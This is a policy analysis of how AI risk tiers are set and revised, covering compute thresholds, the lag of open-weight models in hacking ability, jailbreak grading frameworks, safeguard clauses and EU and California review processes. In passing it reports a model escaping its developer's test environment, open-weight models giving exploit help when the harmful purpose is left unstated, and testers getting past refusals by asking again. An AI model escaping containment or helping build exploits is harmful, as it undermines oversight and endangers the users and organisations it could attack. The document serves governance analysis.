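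OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If nobody can make a convincing case for a model, the developer would have to stop, but at least under a requirement it already knew about.

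### The same duties for every new model

Sorting by release generation avoids the jump in safeguard costs between a score of 59 and a score of 60. Developers have the same duties for every new model, so they gain nothing from a low test score. They instead have an incentive to put off entering a new generation, by delaying a release or presenting a new model as an update to an old one.

The drawback is that harmless models get the full safeguards too. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power to run its newest models, 30 for a dangerous flagship and 70 for cheap models that can't hack. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes 20% as much computing power as running it, so monitoring the flagship alone would take 6 units and monitoring everything would take 20. The extra 14 units add very little safety, and users of the cheap models also have requests blocked and work interrupted.

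No single set of duties suits every model in the top tier. Duties that every developer can meet today may be too weak for a model like Astra, while duties strict enough for a model that nobody knows how to contain would also stop the release of translation tools.

Newness is a sensible basis for duties during training, though, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's ban on live internet access applies to all frontier training, whether or not the model has a High or Critical rating. Its August monitoring rule covered training and evaluation with tools for every model "of Sol capability or higher". The threshold is defined by a named release, but it stays fixed when newer models come out and covers any later model that is at least as capable. A developer can use a forecast to apply it before training, then correct the classification once there are test results.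 From then on, measured capability is the better guide to who should get the model and on what terms.

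## How fast a threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold gets less accurate over time. It starts to miss dangerous models as developers learn to do more with less compute, and to include ordinary ones as they train larger models every year. A capability threshold avoids both problems because it is based on what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. But the safeguards attached to it can stop working. For example, if anyone can download a free model that hacks as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's safeguards on Sol no longer keep that ability from criminals.

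### Dangerous models below the line

Suppose a capability takes C operations of training compute today, and the amount needed falls by a factor g each year. Developers will need C/g after one year, C/g² after two, and after t years

C(t) = C / g^t

To find how long a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP takes to need only 10^25, set g^t equal to 10 and solve for t:

t = ln 10 / ln g

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
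|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Published estimates vary about as widely as the rows of this table. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 3x to 60x a year, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Scher (2025) and Ho (2026). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 1.8x to 5.3x.

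The estimates differ so much partly because researchers have to decide what counts as the same capability and which models to compare. Two pairs of models from Epoch AI's data on training compute and Capabilities Index scores give very different rates. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the compute, which implies a rate of at least 2.8x a year. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the compute, which implies a rate of nearly 4,000x a year. Progress is not that fast, so the second pair mostly shows how much two developers can differ in efficiency at the same time.

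An estimate based on the cheapest model to reach each score will therefore be higher than one based on typical models. It may also count some gains as efficiency when they come from learning from a stronger model's answers or from tuning a model to public benchmarks. A regulator should still take learning from a stronger model seriously, because a developer who is catching up can do it too. Tuning to benchmarks matters less, since it doesn't make a model better at breaking into networks.

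The 60x rate is hard to believe over several years. After three years at that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 4.6 × 10^20, which one graphics card sustaining 10^14 operations a second could do in under two months. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer card were ever enough to train such a model.

Even the slower rates are fast compared with the time it takes to amend a law. The hypothetical company with the hacking model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold of 10^25. If the compute needed falls 3x a year, another developer could train an equally good hacking model below the threshold after about 18 months, or after about 11 months if it falls 6x a year. These figures assume that the compute needed for hacking ability falls at the same rate as for general ability, which nobody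 has established.

The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute required, because chips improve too. At the rate of improvement cited earlier, a 10^26 training run that cost about $70 million in 2024 costs about $26 million three years later. If the compute required also falls by a factor of three each year, the same capability costs just under $1 million by then.

### Other ways to get below the line

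The formula covers training compute only, but a developer or user can replace some of it with compute used when the model runs. In Ansari's illustration, a model that tries many answers needs a hundredth of the training compute. At 3x a year, that saving equals about four years of progress, and it is available immediately to anyone who can pay to run the model. More people will be able to do so as computing capacity grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Ansari adds that developers can compress a model until it runs on consumer hardware, outside the data centres that regulators can most easily watch. But Barnett points out that if reaching a dangerous level of capability takes a lot of computation per task, only large clusters could supply it, and those are easier to find.

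Distillation is another way a capable model can stay below the threshold. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Distributed training spreads one training run over many small clusters. It doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so a model that crosses 10^26 this way is still a frontier model under California law, but the crossing is harder to notice. Ansari reports that software could recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the cloud provider cooperated, but that accuracy falls when a customer splits the work between providers. Since current laws rely on companies' own figures, distributed training mainly helps developers who are willing to misreport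 them.

### Ordinary models above the line

Epoch AI's 2025 report projects how many models will cross a fixed compute threshold. The researchers first estimate the compute of each year's largest training run from the money invested in it, how much computation a dollar of hardware buys, and how long the run lasts. They assume that the compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been since 2010. They then multiply this distribution by the expected number of models and count those above the threshold.

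In the median scenario, about 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and 80 by 2028. The other scenarios vary investment, the total number of models and how many come close to the largest run.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 every year, so a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be about a hundredth of the largest run three years later. Epoch AI expects a training run of 10^26 FLOP to go from the frontier in 2025 to roughly average in 2030.

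*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch's data to make a similar forecast for the lower European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to GovAI's summary, the paper predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028.

These forecasts are difficult to check. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. Starting from 33, the count would have to grow by about 40% to 90% a year to reach the forecast range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, so the range looks reasonable. There is less evidence for 10^26. The mid-2025 count included two models above that threshold, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch's later data adds Grok 4, also speculatively, for a total of three. The projection was about 10 by 2026.

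The shortfall is weak evidence against the projection, because companies now publish few details. Epoch's comparison of 2026 models lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores, and in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The European Commission can demand the real figures, but the public can't tell how many models are above either threshold.

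Regulators might also face more models than Epoch projects. Epoch counts only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and treats all variants built on one training run as a single model. When the report came out, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. As the largest training runs grow further beyond a threshold, more of the models above it will be unrecorded.

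### Both errors at once

Epoch AI's data already contains both errors.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

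Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, is far more capable than GPT-4 but is below the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. Grok 4 exceeds the American threshold and GPT-5 does not, although GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the capability index. The index has wide margins of error, so the two models may be equally capable, but they would still be on different sides of the threshold. The index also measures general ability rather than danger. The European Commission could designate Kimi K2.5 individually, but a state that wanted to cover GPT-5 would have to change its law or show that the compute estimate was too low.

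A regulator can't fix both errors by moving the compute threshold. The regulator would have to raise it 4.6-fold every year to keep pace with the largest training runs, but lower it by a factor of three or more every year to keep covering the same capability. The two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of about 14 after one year and about 190 after two. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the threshold is for watching the leading developers or for catching a particular danger.

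### How far behind open-weight models are

How fast a capability threshold goes out of date depends instead on how long a dangerous ability stays with the few companies that had it first. The usual measure is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, since a model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

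Epoch thinks even these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it about eight months. In spring 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on benchmarks from five fields.

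*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, provides the most direct evidence for hacking. It reports that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner exercises to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

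AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The four-month figure compares GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

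How long an open-weight model takes to catch up depends on whether it has to complete a task once or do so reliably. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 came out in July, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it had not caught up in reliability, averaging 17 steps compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

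The newest figure is from October, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber benchmarks. AISI used different tasks and methods, so the two results do not show whether the gap has grown since AISI's tests.

All of these lags are shorter than a year, which gives sorting by release generation one advantage. Both definitions of a frontier model in the section on choosing a basis compare a new model with models from at least 12 months earlier, so they would include the leading open-weight models on release, however little compute those models had used. The drawback remains that these models could drop out of the class about a year later.

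Company size is a worse basis for a threshold. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it was released. It also reports that Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, almost the same as that of the invented company with the hacking model. If that growth continues, Z.ai will first pass the state laws' $500 million threshold in 2028, so it could not count as a large frontier developer until 2029.

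### More people with the ability, and leaders with more of it

Greater efficiency helps leading developers as well as those behind them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford to reach a given capability, from a performance effect, in which developers who already had that capability can use the same improvements to go further.

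Suppose a leading developer can use 10^27 operations to train a model and a small one can use 10^25, and both need three times less compute each year for the same result. After 2.1 years, the small developer can match a model that took 10^26 operations at the start, and the leader can match one that would have taken 10^28. The leader still has a hundred times as much compute, so it will probably be the first to find any new dangerous capability. Regulators therefore have a good reason to watch the largest developers most closely, even though they can't expect older dangerous capabilities to remain limited to those developers.

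The access effect matters more for a risk tier, because a better model elsewhere doesn't make an old one less dangerous. The performance effect can reduce an old danger only indirectly, for example if a hospital uses the better model to repair its network.

### What safeguards can still contain

By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking, on AISI's short tasks at all four levels of difficulty. OpenAI gave that rating in February as a precaution, so the match doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 has the abilities that define the High level. But OpenAI's safeguards kept the level of skill measured by these tasks out of general circulation for only about four months.

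People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but they may not need to. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when the request didn't mention a harmful purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got around this by asking again.

In the invented cyber threat from the section on writing thresholds, safeguards stopped 30 of the 40 extra groups that a new model would have let attempt a billion-dollar attack. This kept the yearly chance of at least one attack succeeding at about 2.0%. If those 30 groups can download an equally capable model, the chance rises to 4.9%, even though the threshold was in the right place, the original model is still above it, and that model's safeguards work as well as before. To bring the chance back to 2.0%, defenders would have to cut each group's chance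 of success from 0.1% to 0.04%.

The main uncertainty is whether defenders can repair flaws in the time available. If open-weight models reach GPT-6 Astra's level four to seven months after its release, they will do so between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, because Astra may be a larger jump than the models used to calculate that lag, and open-weight developers may decide not to release a model that dangerous. Defenders with access to Astra can use the time to find flaws, but they also have to get the repairs to users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so attackers could use them to locate flaws that users' browsers still had.

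In polls from June and September 2026, Epoch AI found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is some evidence that capable free models don't immediately cause a wave of attacks. But a poll of individuals would probably miss a rise in attacks on companies, and GLM-5.2 had been out for only about three months by the second poll.

The spread of a capability weakens some safeguards much more than others. Refusing requests, vetting customers and protecting the model from theft by criminals all lose most of their value once those criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Monitoring what a model does on its own keeps its value, because a model that escapes from its developer's test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, can do just as much damage whether or not a free model has the same skills. Only its developer can stop it.

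## Revising the tiers

By June 2026 anyone could download a model with hacking skills that the leading companies had been guarding since February. When that happens, the tier built around those skills may need to change. Legislators and regulators usually make that decision if the tier uses a compute threshold, and developers if it uses a capability threshold. They can err by keeping expensive duties that no longer prevent anything or by dropping duties that still stop attacks.

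### Four ways to change a tier

| Change | What it protects against | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the number | A threshold that covers too many harmless models or too few dangerous ones | Raise it just before a particular model would cross it |
| Change the test | A test that every new model passes, or a measure that no longer tracks danger | Pick a test on which the same model scores lower |
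| Merge or add tiers | A level that triggers no duties, or one that covers very different models | Merge away an early warning, or add a top tier so that today's models look moderate |
| Let the threshold move by itself | Delay and lobbying at every revision | Influence whatever the threshold moves with |

Changing a tier's threshold is the easiest revision for outsiders to follow, because they can compare the old value with the new one. A new test is harder to judge. Suppose a developer replaces a hacking test with a more difficult one and keeps the threshold at 60 points. A model that scored 75 on the old test might score 45 on the new one and leave the stricter tier without becoming any less dangerous. To prevent this, the developer can run both tests on models it has already rated and set the new threshold so that those models stay in the same tiers.

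One way to make a compute threshold move automatically is to tie it to the largest known training run. In their study of the EU AI Act, Erben, Negele and colleagues consider setting it at a tenth of that run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A company that then announced a run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and free every model in between, including any of its own, from the presumption of systemic risk. A company that kept its run secret would keep the threshold low for smaller competitors. Erben, Negele and colleagues warn about this kind of strategic disclosure, and add that developers would find it hard to plan and that the threshold would still miss models trained more efficiently.

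On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that developers would review regularly as safety methods, cyber defence and people's own abilities improved, according to the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine. These improvements are a better basis for revising limits than the size of the largest training run, because a limit would rise only when protection had improved. But there is no agreed measure of confidence in safety, and the companies that want to build the next model would supply most of the evidence.

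### Fixed and moving baselines

If a threshold measures uplift against a baseline, a model's tier can change when the baseline moves, even if nobody edits the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. The Forum's members have since chosen different baselines.

OpenAI measures biological and chemical weapons risk against a fixed baseline. For its High threshold, it compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI kept that baseline year in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework.

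The Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, published in November 2026, grades jailbreaks rather than models. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four scales: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Zero for added capability means an attacker gains nothing beyond what existing models and tools already offer, so the baseline moves as those change. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out that a zero in 2026 will probably not mean the same as a zero in 2028. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

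A similar draft that Anthropic published in July uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have earned a high grade. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today earns a grade of zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

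The same can happen to a whole model. In an invented example, 5 in 100 novices completed a dangerous laboratory step with the tools of 2021, and 20 in 100 complete it with a model released in 2026. The stricter tier begins at an uplift of 10 percentage points.

| Year | Success with the best free tools that year | Uplift over the tools of 2021 | Uplift over that year's free tools |
|---|---|---|---|
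| 2026 | 8 in 100 | 15 points, stricter tier | 12 points, stricter tier |
| 2027 | 14 in 100 | 15 points, stricter tier | 6 points, lower tier |
| 2028 | 18 in 100 | 15 points, stricter tier | 2 points, lower tier |

A moving baseline can also miss a steady rise in danger. Suppose each year's best model adds 8 points to the success rate people achieve with free tools, and free models catch up before the next release. No model reaches the 10-point threshold, although the success rate climbs from 5 in 100 to 45 in 100 over five years. With a fixed baseline, the second model would be 16 points above the tools of 2021 and so in the stricter tier.

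A fixed baseline becomes less useful in a different way. Eventually even cheap models will beat the tools of 2021, and developers can't use a tier that contains nearly every new model to decide which ones to guard. The comparison also gets harder to run, because testers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the comparison group used the 2025 internet without language models. That is a fair substitute, but people have used AI to write some of today's web pages.

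Log4Shell is a favourable example for the moving baseline, because the scanners that made the flaw easy to find also let defenders find and repair it. Biology has no equivalent, since nobody becomes immune to a virus when instructions for growing it become freely available. A moving baseline would then lower a model's rating just as the danger was growing. It is safer for software flaws, but only once most users have installed the repairs.

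Anthropic mixes the two approaches in the classifiers for Claude Fable 5. They are meant to block requests for ransomware and other malware whatever rival models can do. For finding software flaws, Anthropic wants to block mainly what other widely available models cannot easily find, so Fable 5 can be allowed to find more as its rivals improve. It makes sense to relax only the restriction on finding flaws, because defenders need to find them but have little use for ransomware. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks also usefully limits discretion by letting assessors raise a calculated grade if they think the formula understates the risk, but not lower it.

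### When a dangerous capability becomes common

Developers and their critics disagree about whether to relax safeguards once a capability is widely available. Those in favour argue that only marginal risk counts, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already possible. OpenAI says in a cybersecurity plan that the most advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. If criminals can download an equally good model, a company that refuses hacking requests mostly hinders the people who repair software.

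The precautionary decision rule supports this argument. In the earlier invented example, the safeguards were worth having if the probability of danger was above 8.3%. If nine in ten attackers could switch to a free model, the safeguards would avert only a tenth as much harm and be worth having only if that probability was above 83%.

The opposing argument is that total risk has probably risen, since more people can now cause the harm. Small additions also accumulate. If ten developers relax their safeguards and each increases the number of successful attacks by 2%, the total rises by about 22% (1.02^10 = 1.219), yet each developer can honestly call its own contribution negligible and defend its decision by pointing to the other nine.

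The marginal-risk argument often assumes that a capability available somewhere is available to everyone. But running a large open-weight model takes expensive chips and some skill, while a company's hosted model needs only a web browser. If 60 of 100 would-be attackers could run the open-weight model, a company that dropped its safeguards could still help the other 40. A developer that cites an open-weight model to justify dropping safeguards should therefore have to estimate how many attackers can run it, which a similar benchmark score doesn't show.

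Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether a safeguard is still worth its drawbacks, while total risk is the right measure for deciding whether a government should do more to protect hospitals or screen DNA orders. A developer can allow for both by leaving the model's rating unchanged and removing only the safeguards that are no longer useful. Governments could then still use the ratings to see how many models have the capability, and the developer would keep monitoring what its own model does, which is useful even when a free rival exists.

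Erben and colleagues mention a better reason to relax a tier, which is that society may adapt. Companies might fix software faster, or use other AI models to detect attacks. Unlike a free rival model, these changes would lower total risk. Officials could also check whether they had happened, for example by measuring how quickly hospitals install the fixes.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI wrote a version of the marginal-risk argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, on three conditions.

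1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The clause leaves the capability threshold unchanged, so the model would keep its rating. The duty to acknowledge the change would let outsiders object. The first condition is weaker, because a company could decide that an extra 2% of attacks is not a meaningful increase.

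The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work best between companies that keep their models on their own servers. It would do little if the rival model was open-weight, because users can remove that model's safeguards, which makes almost any refusal by OpenAI more protective. Open-weight releases are also the most likely reason to use the clause.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows how the clause might work in practice. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks, but OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution, so it would have struggled to confirm rigorously that GLM-5.2 was High. It is good that doubt is enough to add safeguards but removing them takes evidence. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

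Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement. The group could therefore also accept weaker safeguards because a rival had none, and OpenAI might not have to announce the change.

Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training. That change did not depend on any particular release, whereas OpenAI's clause takes effect after a rival has released a dangerous model and covers one kind of danger.

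One of Anthropic's reasons, that it no longer wanted to be the only company to stop, is partly persuasive. If a careful company stops and its competitors carry on, total risk may hardly fall, and the careful company loses influence over how others build and regulate AI. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. Other developers can now cite Anthropic's decision to defend their own. OpenAI later paused some of its work, in August and again in September 2026, without waiting for a rival to do the same. This weakens the claim that stopping alone would do a company too much harm. But neither pause lasted more than about two weeks, so they don't show that a company could stop alone for a year.

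### OpenAI's framework since 2023

OpenAI called its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, a "living document". That version had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the lower two because it had not used them in practice. The change had little effect on OpenAI's duties, since the important boundary, between medium and high, remained as the High threshold. But the public lost an early warning, because a move from low to medium would have shown that a model was getting closer to the stricter duties. OpenAI can now describe a model at either of those former levels only as below High.

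The 2025 revision also split up a category called model autonomy. AI self-improvement became its own category, with High and Critical thresholds, while the ability to work alone for long periods became a research topic with no such thresholds. Ten months later, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards depended on whether the model had this second ability. If the framework had still rated it, OpenAI would have had to publish a rating before release, and both sides could have argued about the evidence for that rating.

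OpenAI announced the next rewrite on 18 August 2026, saying it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Outside organisations will help, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It is less clear who is responsible inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

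OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Meanwhile, it has rated Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and the two GPT-6.2 models against thresholds it had said it was rewriting. Its practices have changed faster than the document. For example, the staged safety reviews it described on 18 November do not replace the definitions of High and Critical. Taking time over new definitions is reasonable, since a rushed threshold could be worse than an old one, but the delay makes it hard for outsiders to tell which parts of the 2025 text OpenAI considers binding.

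The Frontier Governance Framework, by contrast, commits OpenAI to assessing the framework at least every 12 months and publishing an explanation within 30 days of any material change. Outsiders may therefore learn of a new threshold only after OpenAI has begun to use it.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. With launches as frequent as those of autumn 2026, OpenAI could often use the last exemption, even though customers may keep using the older model.

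### Who can change a legal threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.

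The article doesn't specify which way the threshold should move. One reason it gives for an amendment is algorithmic improvement, which favours a lower threshold. But a threshold that reflects the state of the art might have to rise as the largest training runs grow.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think it should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators have too few staff to examine many more, and they consider many of the models above 10^25 outdated and probably harmless. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because lowering it would bring in large numbers of old models.

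The proposal would make the Commission's work manageable, but it would exclude some models that deserve attention. GPT-5 would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is right. The small company's hacking model from the earlier example, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would also lose the presumption. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate such models individually to correct the threshold's errors, but this would help only if officials noticed the models in time.

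The study suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year. At each review, officials would consider how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models are, and how much more efficient training has become. But companies could time training runs to finish just before a review, so the study leans towards a permanent expert body that would monitor developments continuously and adjust the threshold when needed. That body would act faster and build up expertise, but the rules could change in the middle of a company's training run. To make changes more predictable, regulators could publish non-binding forecasts of the threshold and set a minimum period between changes, except in emergencies.

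California relies on its legislature to revise its definitions. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the department cannot change them itself. A California bill that passes in the autumn normally takes effect the following January, so even a quick response to a recommendation takes about a year.

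The next table compares these intervals with the trends in the section on how fast thresholds go out of date. It assumes that each year the largest training run grows 4.6-fold and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third.

| Process | Time | Growth of the largest training run | Fall in compute needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed European review | 6 months | 2.1x | 1.7x |
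| The same, plus three months for objections | 9 months | 3.1x | 2.3x |
| California's annual review | 12 months | 4.6x | 3x |
| The same, plus a year to change the law | 24 months | 21x | 9x |

A review every six months could keep a compute threshold roughly up to date if officials set each new value to allow for the next six months of growth. California's process is too slow for that, and neither is fast enough to keep up with capabilities. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the leading models' hacking skills, and OpenAI went from doubting Astra's rating to confirming it in 25 days. Legislators can adjust who must test and report at the pace of these reviews, but decisions about a particular model's safeguards need someone who can act within days.

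### Limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, American export controls on supercomputers set a limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above the limit to many countries. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
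| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. It stayed the same for the first three and a half, while ordinary business computers caught up with it. Presidents Clinton and Bush then announced five increases in two and a half years. By then the limit was of little use for identifying dangerous computers, because officials were mostly raising it above the performance of machines that anyone could buy.

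The officials had also kept a measure that no longer worked. In December 2000 Congress's auditors called the controls ineffective, because they applied to individual computers while buyers could link many weaker ones into a powerful cluster. Changing the threshold could not have solved that problem. The government did not replace MTOPS with a different measure of performance until 2006. Training compute could fail in the same way if developers keep shifting computation from training to the time when a model answers questions. Officials would not detect that failure by considering only whether 10^25 should become 10^26, so at each review they should also check whether training compute still predicts which models are dangerous.
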